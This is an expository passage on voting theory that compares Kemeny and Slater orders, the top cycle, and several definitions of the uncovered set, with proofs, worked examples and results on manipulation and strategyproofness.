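The first sum is the same for every ranking, so a Kemeny order is one whose reversals have the smallest total margin. The title of Peters's paper indicates that finding such an order is computationally hard. In the running example, each of the ten minorities is one voter and each margin is 1, so a b c d e has the minimum total of 10 + 2 = 12 disagreements, five with the second ballot and seven with the third.

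Slater's and Kemeny's rules can give different results when the majority margins are unequal. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, reversing any one arc produces a ranking, so there are three Slater orders and all three candidates tie. Kemeny's rule reverses only the arc with the smallest margin, A's six-vote victory over B, and elects B, as Condorcet proposed.

Neither kind of order reverses an arc between blocks. If a ranking did, listing the blocks in their proper order and keeping the order within each block would remove those reversals without adding any. The winners under both rules therefore always come from the top cycle.

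### Three voters, and more than three

Milosz, Pierrot and Hamel (2018), in *Median of 3 Permutations, 3-Cycles and 3-Hitting Set Problem*, proved that with three voters, if x beats y and the arc between them lies on no three-cycle, then every Kemeny order (an order that reverses as little as possible) ranks x above y. This settles many pairs before the search for a Kemeny order begins. Hamel (2019), in *Median of permutations*, reports that fixing these pairs first made a standard solver 1.6 times faster on random ballots and 3.7 times faster on real data.

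In 2026 Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved a stronger statement. In every tournament, whatever the number of voters, each arc that a Slater order reverses is the only reversed arc on some three-cycle.

For the proof, take a Slater order that reverses the arc from x to y, and so ranks y above x. Suppose every three-cycle through this arc contains another reversed arc. Then each of the k alternatives between y and x in the order must either beat y or lose to x. Otherwise there would be some z with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x, and only the first of these arcs would be reversed. Let p of the k alternatives lose to x and q of them beat y, so that p + q ≥ k. Moving x up to just above y changes the number of reversed arcs by k − 2p − 1, and moving y down to just below x changes it by k − 2q − 1. The changes sum to 2(k − p − q) − 2, which is negative, so at least one of the moves reduces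 the number of reversed arcs. This is a contradiction, because a Slater order has the fewest reversed arcs of any order.

With three voters, at most one voter opposes each arc, and every voter opposes at least one arc of any three-cycle. Each arc of a three-cycle therefore has exactly one opponent and a margin of 1. Slater orders reverse only arcs that lie in three-cycles, so the total margin of the arcs they reverse equals the number of those arcs, and no ranking can have a smaller total. The Slater orders and the Kemeny orders are therefore the same for three voters, which proves the 2018 theorem. In any tournament, a Slater order ranks x above y whenever x covers y, so Slater winners are uncovered.

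Milosz and colleagues conjectured that their theorem about Kemeny orders holds for any odd number of voters. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found that it fails from five voters on. Their example with nine voters is the easiest to check. Four voters rank B C D A, three rank A C D B, and two rank D A B C. The majorities are:

| Arc | Margin | On a three-cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1 | no |
| A beats C | 1 | yes |
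| D beats B | 1 | yes |
| B beats C | 3 | yes |
| D beats A | 3 | yes |
| C beats D | 5 | yes |

The unique Slater order reverses only C's victory over D, which has a margin of 5. The unique Kemeny order, B C D A, reverses the three arcs of margin 1, for a total of 3. Kemeny's rule minimizes the total margin of the reversed arcs, so it elects B even though A covers B.

A second conjecture from 2018 was that, with three voters, the minimum number of arcs needed to break every three-cycle is also enough to break every cycle. Hamel reports that solving the simpler problem, which considers only three-cycles, was 19 times faster on random ballots and 187 times faster on real data. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan confirmed by computer that the two numbers are equal for all tournaments with up to ten alternatives, but found a three-voter counterexample with eleven, where breaking every three-cycle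 takes 16 arcs and breaking every cycle takes 17.

### Why the top cycle is too coarse

The top cycle has a clear meaning and is quick to compute, but it often excludes few alternatives, and in the running example it excludes none. It keeps e, even though e wins only once and a covers it, because e beats b, b beats d, and d beats a.

The top cycle can even include an alternative that every voter ranks below another. For example, with the ballots D A B C, A B C D and B C D A, all three voters prefer B to C. But two of them prefer A to B, two prefer D to A, and two prefer C to D, so all four alternatives are in the top cycle. A committee that started at B could move to A, then to D, then to C, with a two-thirds majority each time, and end at an outcome that every voter likes less than B. B and C can be replaced by a list of any length, in the same order on every ballot. If the list has ten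 alternatives, the last is still in the top cycle although every voter ranks it below the other nine.

*Majoritarian Assignment Rules* gives a more extreme example of the top cycle's coarseness. The alternatives are the ways of assigning n houses to n people, one each, and people care only about their own house. For n ≥ 5, the top cycle always contains one assignment, two, all but two, all but one, or all of them. With five people there are 120 assignments, so the top cycle contains either at most two or at least 118. Most profiles in this setting have just two uncovered assignments.

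Brandt and Lederer defend the top cycle as hard to manipulate. Suppose two voters rank A B C, two rank C A B, and one ranks B C A. Kemeny's rule ties A and C. If the last voter pretends to rank C B A, C becomes the Condorcet winner and wins alone, a sure gain for this voter, whose last choice is A. Under the top cycle, the same lie changes the winners from all three to C alone. This removes the voter's favorite as well as the voter's last choice, so it is not a sure gain. Brandt and Lederer prove that among rules that depend only on margins, the top cycle is the only one that gives the same result when every voter is duplicated, can return any set of winners for some profile, and never allows a sure gain of this kind.

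They concede that the top cycle may include alternatives that everyone ranks below another, but consider this tolerable because unanimity is unlikely in a large electorate and most recorded elections have a Condorcet winner. The first reason is good for large electorates but not for a committee of three. The second is weaker, because when there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle elects the same alternative as every other Condorcet extension. The top cycle's protection against manipulation also depends partly on a drawback of the rule, which leaves so many winners for a later tie-break to choose from that voters cannot be sure of gaining.

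## The uncovered set, with and without majority ties

An alternative belongs to the top cycle if it reaches every other alternative by a chain of arcs of any length. The uncovered set allows chains of at most two arcs, although it is usually defined in terms of covering rather than chains.

The idea has several sources. In 1953 H. G. Landau, who studied pecking orders among animals, proved that the animal that dominates the most others dominates each of the rest through one intermediary. In 1959 Donald Gillies used a version of covering in the theory of cooperative games, where players form coalitions. Brandt and colleagues credit Peter Fishburn (1977) and the political scientist Nicholas Miller (1980) with independently proposing the uncovered set as a way to choose winners. Graph theorists call the alternatives in the uncovered set the kings of the tournament.

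### Why some alternative is always uncovered

In a tournament, x covers y if x beats everything that y beats. This condition also ensures that x beats y, because if y beat x, then x would have to beat itself. Equivalently, x covers y exactly when everything that beats x also beats y. In *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, Miller (2006) lists eight such conditions, which are all equivalent when there are no ties.

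Covering is transitive. Suppose x covers y and y covers z. Then y beats z and everything that z beats. Since x beats everything that y beats, x also beats z and everything that z beats, so x covers z.

If x covers y, then x beats everything y beats, and also y itself. Moving from a covered alternative to one that covers it therefore always increases the number of wins, so a sequence of such moves must end, and it can end only at an uncovered alternative. Covering is transitive, so the last alternative in the sequence covers the first. The uncovered set is therefore never empty, and every alternative outside it is covered by some member of it.

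The same count shows that nothing can cover an alternative with the most wins, because the alternative that covered it would have even more. Copeland winners are therefore always uncovered. An uncovered alternative need not be a Copeland winner, as the running example will show.

### At most two steps

An alternative x is uncovered exactly when it reaches each of its rivals by a chain of one or two arcs. So for any rival y that x does not beat directly, there must be a z that loses to x and beats y. Brandt and colleagues trace this two-step principle to a 1984 paper by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast.

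If y covers x, then y beats x and everything that x beats, so no chain of one or two arcs leads from x to y. Conversely, suppose there is no such chain. Then x does not beat y, so y beats x. Nothing that x beats can beat y either, so y beats everything that x beats and therefore covers x.

In the running example, the principle gives the uncovered set directly from the list of dominions.

| Alternative | Beats | Reaches in two steps |
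|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | d (through b or c) |
| b | c, d | a (through d), e (through c or d) |
| c | d, e | a (through d), b (through e) |
| d | a, e | b (through a or e), c (through a) |
| e | b | c and d (through b) |

Only e cannot reach every other alternative in at most two arcs. Its shortest chain to a goes through b and d and has three arcs, so a covers e. The uncovered set is therefore {a, b, c, d}. Three of its members have only two wins each, so an alternative can be uncovered without being a Copeland winner.

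A computer can carry out the same check with matrices. Let M have a 1 in row x and column y if x beats y, and a 0 otherwise. For the running example,

| M | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry of M² in row x and column y is the number of alternatives z such that x beats z and z beats y. In row b and column e it is 2, because b beats c and d, which both beat e. Adding M counts the direct wins, and adding the identity matrix I puts a 1 on the diagonal, so no alternative fails only because it does not reach itself.

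| M² + M + I | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An alternative is uncovered exactly when its row has no zero. The only zero is in row e and column a, so e is the only covered alternative. Most of the computation is one matrix multiplication, which takes about m³ steps by the standard method and fewer by faster ones.

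Brandt and colleagues mention that the uncovered set can also be described in terms of smaller elections. Every alternative is the Condorcet winner of the election among itself and the alternatives it beats. It is uncovered exactly when no larger election containing all of these alternatives has a Condorcet winner, because that winner would have to beat it and everything it beats. In the example, c wins the election among c, d and e, and adding a, b or both leaves no Condorcet winner. Alternative e beats only b, and adding a and c to the election between e and b makes a the Condorcet winner.

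### How large the set can be

Every uncovered alternative is in the top cycle, since it reaches all the others. The uncovered set can be smaller than the top cycle, as in the running example, where e is in the top cycle but is covered. If there is a Condorcet winner, it covers everything else and is the only uncovered alternative.

Without a Condorcet winner, every uncovered alternative loses to another uncovered alternative. To see this, let x be uncovered and let y be any alternative that beats x. If y is uncovered, the claim holds for x. If y is covered, some uncovered w covers it, so w beats everything that y beats, including x.

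The uncovered set of a tournament has one member if there is a Condorcet winner and at least three otherwise. It cannot have exactly two, because each would have to lose to the other.

The uncovered set can also contain every alternative, as in a three-cycle, or in the tournament on five alternatives that Moon built so that every arc lies on a three-cycle. This cannot happen with four alternatives. A Condorcet winner or loser rules it out. Otherwise, two alternatives have two wins each, and the other two, p and q, have one each, with p beating q. Both of the stronger alternatives beat p, and since q has only one win, at least one of them also beats q and therefore covers p.

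### Applying the rule twice

Suppose a committee uses the uncovered set to draw up a shortlist and then applies the same rule to the shortlist. In the running example, the shortlist is {a, b, c, d}. With e gone, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats only d, and d beats a. Since b beats c and everything that c beats, b covers c and the committee drops c.

In the full tournament, c reached b only through e. So c made the shortlist only because e, which was eliminated, was on the original ballot. This is awkward for a rule meant to identify the serious contenders. Copeland's rule has a similar problem in the tournament on a, b, c and d. There, a and b tie with two wins each, and a then beats b when the committee compares only those two.

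The committee could repeat the rule until nothing changes. Here it would stop at {a, b, d}, a three-cycle. Brandt and Fischer (2008), in *Computing the Minimal Covering Set*, call the result the iterated uncovered set. Brandt and colleagues warn, however, that iterated rules like this often violate monotonicity, meaning a winner can drop out after gaining a victory. The minimal covering set, also {a, b, d} here, is monotonic, and applying its rule again leaves it unchanged.

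### Four kinds of covering

All these arguments use the fact that if x does not beat y, then y beats x. This is no longer true when there are ties, so definitions of covering that are equivalent without ties can differ with them.

Whether two alternatives tie can depend on what counts as a majority. In Miller's example, three of seven voters prefer x, two prefer y and two are indifferent. Under the definition of the majority graph used so far, x beats y because more voters prefer it. If a majority must be more than half of all the voters, the two tie.

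Duggan's *Uncovered Sets* (2011) compares several definitions of covering. He names three after Gillies, Georges Bordes and Richard McKelvey, and adds one of his own, deep covering. Brandt and Fischer call the three older ones upward, downward and bidirectional. Under all four, x can cover y only if x beats y. The table gives the further condition for each definition and the corresponding version of the two-step principle.

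| Version | x covers y if, in addition, | x is uncovered if, for every y that beats x, there is a z such that |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies (upward) | everything that beats x also beats y | x beats or ties z, and z beats y |
| Bordes (downward) | x beats everything that y beats | x beats z, and z beats or ties y |
| McKelvey (both) | both of these conditions hold | x beats or ties z, and z beats or ties y, with at least one win |
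| Deep | x beats everything that y beats or ties | x beats or ties z, and z beats or ties y |

In a tournament, the four definitions of covering are the same. With ties, each covering relation is still transitive, so with finitely many alternatives none of the four uncovered sets is empty. A stricter definition of covering removes fewer alternatives. The deep uncovered set therefore contains the McKelvey set, which contains both the Gillies set and the Bordes set.

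Four ballots are enough to separate them: x y z, x y z, y z x and z x y. x beats y and y beats z, both by 3–1, and x ties with z.

- Under the Gillies definition, x covers y, because nothing beats x. But y does not cover z, because x beats y and only ties with z. The uncovered set is {x, z}.
- Under the Bordes definition, y covers z, because z beats nothing. But x does not cover y, because y beats z and x does not. The uncovered set is {x, y}.
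- McKelvey's definition requires both conditions, and neither pair meets both. The uncovered set is {x, y, z}, and so is the deep uncovered set.

The matrix test needs only small changes. In *Matrix-Vector Representation of Various Solution Concepts*, Aleskerov and Subochev (2009) define a matrix U with a 1 wherever the row alternative beats or ties the column alternative, counting each alternative as tied with itself. An alternative is uncovered if its row has no zero in U + UM (Gillies), U + MU (Bordes), U + UM + MU (McKelvey) or U² (deep). With the four ballots, U has two zeros, one in row y, column x, and one in row z, column y. Adding MU fills the zero in row y, because y beats z and z ties with x. Adding UM fills the zero in row z, because z ties with x and x beats y.

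The Gillies set and the Bordes set can have no member in common. Brandt and Fischer, and Duggan, use a graph with six alternatives in which each alternative beats the next in the cycle a, b, c, d, e, f, a. Also, b beats d, d beats f, and f beats b. All other pairs tie. Alternative a covers b upward because f, the only alternative that beats a, also beats b. Alternative f covers a downward because f also beats b, the only alternative that a beats. The graph is unchanged when every alternative is shifted two places along the cycle, so the Gillies set is {a, c, e} and the Bordes set is {b, d, f}. The McKelvey set contains all six alternatives.

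Every alternative in this graph has as many wins as losses, so the difference between the two does not distinguish them. The Gillies set contains the alternatives with one win and one loss, and the Bordes set contains those with two of each. In general, the Gillies condition depends on how few alternatives defeat x, and the Bordes condition depends on how many x defeats.

In the four-voter version of the running example, where only the arcs from d to a and from e to b remain, the Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey versions all return {c, d, e}, the three unbeaten alternatives. The deep version returns all five. For example, d does not deeply cover a, because d would have to beat everything that a ties with, including c, and d only ties with c.

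### What speaks for each version

Part of the confusion over definitions is accidental. Miller's 1980 article dealt with tournaments and mentioned ties in a footnote. By his account, a typing error there produced a definition he had not intended, under which two tied alternatives can cover each other. If they are the only two alternatives, nothing is uncovered. His 1983 correction appeared without the inclusion symbols. Miller also reports Elizabeth Penn's observation that several papers cite McKelvey but give the Gillies definition. He compares ten definitions and considers McKelvey's the most authoritative, mainly because researchers on spatial voting usually cite it, though this does not show that the definition is better.

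Penn's 2006 results, which Miller summarizes, show how much the choice of definition can matter. Suppose several people divide a dollar by majority vote and each wants as large a share as possible. Every division that wastes nothing is uncovered under the Gillies and McKelvey definitions, but under the Bordes definition only those that also give something to more than half of the people are uncovered.

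An example with three people shows why. A division that gives one person the whole dollar beats no other division of the full dollar, because any change benefits at least one of the other two people. A division that splits the dollar between those two beats the first division, and therefore covers it downward, because the first division has no victories to match.

Upward covering fails here because any division that beats the one-person division is itself beaten by a division that only ties with the one-person division. To beat the one-person division, a division must give something to both of the others. If the share of one of those two is then divided between the remaining two people, the new division beats the previous one by two votes to one, but only ties with the one-person division. So the Bordes version excludes an outcome that looks unreasonable as a majority choice, and the other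 two versions keep it.

Duggan compares the versions on several other criteria, including whether the set contains the platforms that two competing parties would adopt. Suppose each party picks an alternative, and the party whose alternative beats the other's wins. When there is no Condorcet winner, the parties generally have to randomize. With finitely many alternatives, the McKelvey set contains every platform that a party adopts with positive probability in some equilibrium. The Gillies and Bordes sets can contain none of these platforms, and Duggan gives a ten-alternative example for each set. If the voters also act strategically, the parties may choose platforms outside the McKelvey set, but the deep set still contains them.

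The deep set is also the set of alternatives that would be uncovered under at least one way of breaking the ties. If x is in the deep set, we can break every tie involving x in favor of x, and every tie between an alternative that beats x and one that does not in favor of the one that does not. These choices never conflict, and they turn each two-step chain from x to an alternative that beats it into two wins. Conversely, any chain of wins after the ties are broken was a chain of wins and ties before. With the four ballots above, breaking the tie in favor of x makes x the Condorcet winner, and breaking it in favor of z creates a cycle with three uncovered alternatives.

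Brandt and colleagues point out that a tie in the graph can also stand for a comparison that nobody has made yet. In that case the deep set contains the alternatives that might still turn out to be uncovered, so it is useful for excluding alternatives early but less suitable as a final choice.

The deep set's main weakness is that it may include an alternative that every voter ranks below another. In Duggan's example, two voters rank x y z and two rank z x y. All four prefer x to y, but y is in the deep set because it ties with z, which ties with x. The McKelvey set is {x, z}. McKelvey's version and the two smaller ones always exclude an alternative that everyone ranks below another, as the uncovered set does in a tournament.

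Duggan also defines a shallow uncovered set, which is smaller than all the others. For every other alternative, a member of this set must either beat it or beat something that beats it. With the ballots x y z, x y z, y z x and z x y, the set is {x}, arguably the natural choice, because x is the only alternative that nothing beats. But if there are only two alternatives and they tie, the shallow set is empty, so it cannot serve as a voting rule.

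McKelvey's version is the safest of these for a finite list of candidates or bills. It removes an alternative only when both the victories and the defeats support doing so, and it respects unanimous preferences. Of the three older versions, only this one guarantees that a minimal covering set exists and is unique, but it leaves a larger set of winners.

In spatial models, the alternatives are points in a plane or a higher-dimensional space. The choice matters less in these models when the number of voters is odd, because ties then occur only along thin boundaries, as Miller notes. With an even number, ties can fill whole regions. Researchers often estimate the uncovered set in spatial models by replacing the space with a grid of points. Duggan proves that as the grid becomes finer, any limit of the estimates lies within the deep uncovered set, whichever version the researchers compute.

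### Assigning houses

Some problems have ties however many people vote. In the house assignments mentioned earlier, people are indifferent between two assignments that give them the same house. If two people exchange houses and both prefer the same one, one gains and the other loses, so the assignments before and after the exchange tie. Among any three people, at least two agree on which of two given houses is better, so with three or more people there are always ties.

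In a small example of what covering does here, person 1 ranks the houses p r q, person 2 ranks them p q r, and person 3 ranks them q r p. An assignment lists the houses of persons 1, 2 and 3 in that order. If they choose houses in the same order, the result is p q r. No other assignment makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. But persons 2 and 3 both prefer r p q, which gives each of them their first choice.

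The assignment r p q beats all the others except p r q, with which it ties because persons 1 and 2 both prefer p to r. No assignment beats either of them. So r p q covers the other four assignments under the McKelvey definition, leaving exactly two uncovered, which is impossible in a tournament.

*Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (February 2026) reports a search through all 9,078,630 preference profiles for five people and five houses, with profiles that differ only in the names of the people or houses counted once. The most common size of the uncovered set was two for all three versions: Gillies, Bordes and McKelvey.

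The researchers also drew 1,000 random profiles for seven people. The Bordes and McKelvey sets were almost the same throughout, and their most common size was again two. The Gillies set most often had four members but was the smallest on average. According to the paper, this is because many small assignment problems have an assignment that nothing beats. Under the Gillies definition, such an assignment covers everything it beats, as x covered y in the earlier example with four ballots.

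These sets are also much smaller than the set of Pareto-optimal assignments, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the example with houses p, q and r, two of the three Pareto-optimal assignments are uncovered. In all the random profiles, every ranking is equally likely, but real people often want the same houses.

A small uncovered set can still exclude fairer outcomes. The paper gives a profile with seven people and only two uncovered assignments, each of which gives somebody their fourth choice or worse. Another assignment gives all seven people one of their top three choices. Majority comparisons count how many people gain and how many lose, so they can favor an assignment that gives several people small gains but causes one person a large loss.

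The set is also hard to compute from the matrix M, which would have about 13 trillion entries for ten people because they have 3,628,800 possible assignments. Nobody knows whether one can efficiently find even one uncovered assignment, or check whether a given assignment is uncovered. The paper suggests a shortcut through rank-maximal assignments, which give as many people as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second choice, and so on. There are efficient methods for finding these. In every profile with up to five people, all rank-maximal assignments were uncovered, but it is an open question whether this holds for larger groups.

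## Properties that single out the uncovered set

Covering is one of many ways to narrow down the top cycle. To argue for it over the others, theorists state axioms, which are general conditions on how a rule should behave, and prove which rules satisfy them. One such theorem shows that certain rules must elect every uncovered alternative, and another shows that certain rules can elect only uncovered alternatives.

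### Choosing from two lists and from their union

Hervé Moulin characterized the uncovered set in 1986 with three conditions on a tournament solution:

- It elects only the Condorcet winner when there is one.
- It is neutral, so the names of the alternatives make no difference.
- It satisfies expansion. If it chooses x from a set B and also from a set C, it chooses x from the union of B and C.

The uncovered set is the finest solution that satisfies all three properties, so any other such solution elects at least the uncovered alternatives in every tournament.

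The proof uses the two-step principle. Let x be uncovered and let y be any rival. If x beats y, then x is the Condorcet winner of the pair, so the rule chooses x from it. If y beats x, then x beats some z that beats y. These three form a cycle, so by neutrality the rule chooses all of them. Either way, the rule chooses x from a set that includes y. The union of these sets over all rivals is the whole tournament, so by expansion the rule chooses x from the whole tournament.

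The uncovered set satisfies expansion, because if x reaches everything in B in at most two arcs inside B, and everything in C in at most two arcs inside C, then x reaches everything in B ∪ C in at most two arcs inside B ∪ C.

In the running example, c belongs to the three-cycles a, c, d and b, c, e. Together these cycles contain all five alternatives, so any rule that satisfies Moulin's conditions must elect c. The argument does not apply to e, because a beats e and no three-cycle contains both a and e.

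All three conditions are necessary. Copeland's rule satisfies the first two but violates expansion, because it chooses d, along with others, from {a, b, d, e} and from {a, c, d}, but chooses only a from all five alternatives. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) describes a rule that fails only neutrality. It fixes an order of the alternatives in advance and breaks each cycle at the arc leaving the member that comes first in that order. From a three-cycle it elects just one alternative. If we drop the first condition, we could reverse every arc and take the uncovered set of the resulting graph, but this rule elects Condorcet losers.

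Expansion comes from the theory of individual choice, where its counterpart, contraction, requires that whatever a person chooses from a set, they also choose from any smaller set that contains it. Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a person satisfies both conditions exactly when they always choose the best available options according to one fixed preference. A rule that decides pairs by majority can satisfy expansion but not contraction, since whatever it elects from a three-cycle loses to one of the other two alternatives. Brandt and Dong note that theorists blame contraction for many impossibility results in social choice, and that expansion is much less harmful.

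They also describe several rules that satisfy expansion as deleting arcs and then electing the alternatives that no remaining arc points to. In a tournament, the uncovered set deletes the arcs on three-cycles, which matches Moon's description of it, and the top cycle deletes the arcs on cycles of any length. Kemeny's rule also breaks cycles, but the arcs it reverses in a cycle can depend on alternatives outside that cycle, so it violates expansion. When ties are possible, Brandt and Dong characterize Gillies's version of the uncovered set as the finest rule that satisfies expansion and two further conditions.

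### What the graph guarantees about unanimity

An alternative is Pareto-optimal if there is no other alternative that every voter prefers to it. Suppose every voter prefers x to y. Then anyone who ranks y above z also ranks x above z, so x beats everything that y beats. Since x also beats y, x covers y. Uncovered alternatives are therefore Pareto-optimal.

The converse is false for a given set of ballots. In the running example, every victory is 2–1, so someone always prefers the loser, and all five alternatives are Pareto-optimal, including the covered alternative e. But three other ballots produce the same graph:

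- Ballot 1: a e b c d
- Ballot 2: b c d a e
- Ballot 3: d a c e b

The ten majorities point the same way as before, but now all three voters prefer a to e. In the original profile, the third voter preferred e to a. A rule that depends only on the graph gives the same result for both profiles, so if it elects e in the first, it also elects e in the second, even though every voter there prefers a.

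Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2015), in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality*, proved that every majority graph, with or without ties, comes from some profile in which the Pareto-optimal alternatives are exactly the uncovered ones, by McKelvey's definition. So if we know only the graph, the uncovered alternatives are the ones we can be sure are Pareto-optimal. Therefore, a majoritarian rule never elects an alternative that everyone ranks below another if and only if it always chooses from the uncovered set.

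*Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving* (Brandt and Geist, 2016) gives a simple construction for tournaments that handles one covered alternative at a time. If a covers e, it produces voters who all prefer a to e and whose majority graph is the given tournament. For each third alternative x, the majorities among a, e and x form a ranking with a above e, because the arc from a to e lies on no three-cycle. The construction adds two voters with this ranking, one at the top of the ballot and one at the bottom, who order the remaining alternatives in opposite ways. For each arc from y to z that involves neither a nor e, it adds one voter with y z a e at the top and one with a e y z at the bottom, again with the others in opposite orders. As in McGarvey's proof, the voters in each pair cancel except on the intended comparisons. The running example takes 12 voters this way,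 although the three ballots above also suffice.

The theorem assumes that any number of voters is possible. A computer search found a majority graph with a single covering pair. Three voters can produce this graph, but only if the covered alternative is Pareto-optimal. It takes five voters to produce the same graph with another alternative unanimously preferred to the covered one. So in a committee known to have three members, a majoritarian rule could sometimes elect a covered alternative without ever going against a unanimous preference.

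This result implies that a tournament solution that satisfies Pareto optimality can elect only uncovered alternatives, so it elects only the Condorcet winner when there is one. If it also satisfies expansion, it must elect all the uncovered alternatives, by Moulin's theorem. The uncovered set is therefore the only tournament solution that satisfies both expansion and Pareto optimality.

### Stronger winners, fewer losers and clones

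Brandt and colleagues single out three further properties as especially important for tournament solutions.

The uncovered set is monotonic, meaning that a winner that gains a victory stays a winner. It keeps all its chains of one or two arcs to the other alternatives, because the only arc that disappears points toward the winner, and none of these chains uses that arc.

A solution is stable if it chooses a set X from both B and C exactly when it chooses X from their union. In particular, removing losing alternatives must leave the winners unchanged. The uncovered set violates this condition. In the running example, removing the loser e also removes c from the uncovered set. Someone who wants c to lose might therefore persuade the sponsors of e to withdraw their proposal, which has no chance of winning.

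Composition-consistency concerns how a solution treats clones. A component is a set of clones, meaning that every outsider either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Different versions of the same bill might form a component. If we divide a tournament into components and shrink each one to a single point, a composition-consistent solution selects the same alternatives as it would by choosing first among the points and then within each winning component.

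The uncovered set is composition-consistent. If there is no direct arc from one component to another, a two-arc chain from the first to the second must pass through a third component, so it corresponds to a chain between the points that represent the components. A two-arc chain between members of the same component must stay inside it, because no outsider loses to one member and beats another.

Copeland's rule is sensitive to clones. Suppose that in the running example three versions of d replace it, and they beat one another in a cycle. Then b has four wins, against c and the three versions of d, and c also has four, against the three versions and e. Alternative a still has three, so b and c now tie for the win under Copeland's rule, even though a was the only winner before. The uncovered set still contains a, b and c, and all three versions of d take the place of d.

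### Comparing sets of winners

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always returns a single winner and can elect any of three or more alternatives, then either one voter dictates the result or voters can sometimes gain by lying. The theorem does not apply directly to tournament solutions, which may return several winners. To tell whether a voter gains by lying under a tournament solution, we need to know when the voter prefers one set of winners to another.

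Under Kelly's comparison, a voter prefers X to a different set Y if every member of X is at least as good as every member of Y. This is the natural comparison for voters who know nothing about how the final winner will be chosen from the set. Under Fishburn's comparison, a voter prefers X to a different set Y if every alternative in X but not in Y is better than everything in Y, and every alternative in Y but not in X is worse than everything in X.

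Suppose a voter ranks u first, v second and w third, and the winners change from {u, v, w} to {u, v}. This is a gain in Fishburn's sense but not in Kelly's, because v in the new set is worse than u in the old one. Fishburn's comparison makes sense if a chair breaks ties by a fixed ranking that the voters do not know. If the chair would have picked w, the voter now gets something better, and otherwise the chair's pick stays the same. Every gain in Kelly's sense is also a gain in Fishburn's, so Fishburn gains are harder for a rule to prevent.

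Many familiar rules allow even Kelly gains. In the running example, Copeland's rule elects a, the last choice of the third voter, whose ballot is c e b d a. If this voter submits c b e d a instead, b beats e and ties with a at three wins each. Since the voter prefers b to a, the change from {a} to {a, b} is a Kelly gain. Under the uncovered set, the same false ballot hurts the voter. It makes b cover c, the voter's favorite, so the winners change from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b, d}.

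Under the uncovered set, no voter can gain in Kelly's sense by lying about their preferences. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt 2010) proves this from a stronger property, set-monotonicity. A rule is set-monotonic if the winners stay the same whenever a voter moves a losing alternative down. Suppose a lie under such a rule changes the winners from Y to X, which the liar prefers in Kelly's sense. Let m be the member of X that the liar likes least. In the liar's true ranking, all of X is at m or above, and all of Y is at m or below. Consider a third ballot that first ranks m and everything truly above it, in the order they have in the lie, and then ranks the rest in their true order.

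Compared with the honest ballot, no member of Y has dropped below anything it was above, so only losing alternatives have moved down and the winners are still Y. Compared with the dishonest ballot, no member of X has dropped below anything it was above, so the winners are still X, which contradicts the winners being Y.

The uncovered set is not set-monotonic, since moving the loser e below b on the third ballot eliminated c. However, the minimal covering set, which is a subset of the uncovered set, is set-monotonic. If a voter prefers one uncovered set to another in Kelly's sense, the same preference holds between the two minimal covering sets, unless both consist of the same single alternative. In that case, this alternative is the Condorcet winner both times, so the uncovered set has not changed either. Any lie that succeeded under the uncovered set would therefore also succeed under the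 minimal covering set, which set-monotonicity rules out.

This is a weak guarantee. Brandt points out that any rule that always returns more than m/2 + 1 of the m alternatives satisfies it, regardless of the rule's other properties, because two sets that large overlap too much for Kelly's comparison to apply.

The guarantee also depends on strict ballots. If voters may be indifferent, every Condorcet extension allows Kelly gains with three or more alternatives. Brandt's proof uses a symmetric profile in which, whichever alternative wins, two voters rank it last and are indifferent among all the others. If both voters move one particular other alternative to the top, it becomes the Condorcet winner and therefore the only winner. When they change their ballots one after the other, one of the changes must remove the alternative they dislike from the set of winners, and the voter who makes that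 change gains by lying. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) proves the related result that no Pareto-optimal rule based on majority margins is safe from Kelly gains when ballots may contain ties.

### A theorem found by computer

Under Fishburn's comparison, voters can manipulate the uncovered set even with strict ballots. Moon's tournament, in which p beats q, q beats x, y and z, each of these beats p, and x, y and z form a cycle, is the majority graph of these five ballots:

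- Ballot 1: x q y z p
- Ballot 2: y z p q x
- Ballot 3: y q z x p
- Ballot 4: p q z x y
- Ballot 5: x p q y z

All five alternatives are uncovered. If the first voter submits x y p q z instead, y beats q and p beats z. Then y covers p and q covers z, so the uncovered set becomes {q, x, y}. By lying, the first voter has eliminated their two worst alternatives.

Brandt and Geist proved that with five or more alternatives, every Pareto-optimal majoritarian rule, even one that selects fewer winners than the uncovered set, sometimes lets a voter gain in Fishburn's sense by misreporting preferences. With up to four alternatives, the uncovered set itself never allows such a gain.

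They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Checking the rules one by one would be impractical because there are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose a set of winners for each tournament on five alternatives, even when tournaments that differ only in the names of the alternatives count as one.

First, they reduced the problem from ballots to pairs of tournaments and a single ranking. A voter who lies can reverse an arc from x to y only if they truly prefer x to y. Conversely, if a voter's true ranking agrees with every arc of one tournament that is reversed in another, McGarvey's construction provides other voters who make this voter decisive on exactly those arcs.

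The formula has a variable for each pair of a tournament and a possible set of winners, and the variable is true if the rule chooses that set from that tournament. There are 12 tournaments up to renaming and 31 nonempty sets, so 372 variables are enough. The clauses require the rule to choose exactly one set from each tournament, to respect neutrality, and to choose only uncovered alternatives, which by the Pareto theorem is the same as Pareto optimality. For each possible Fishburn gain, another clause forbids the combination of choices that would allow it. The solver found within seconds that no assignment satisfies the formula.

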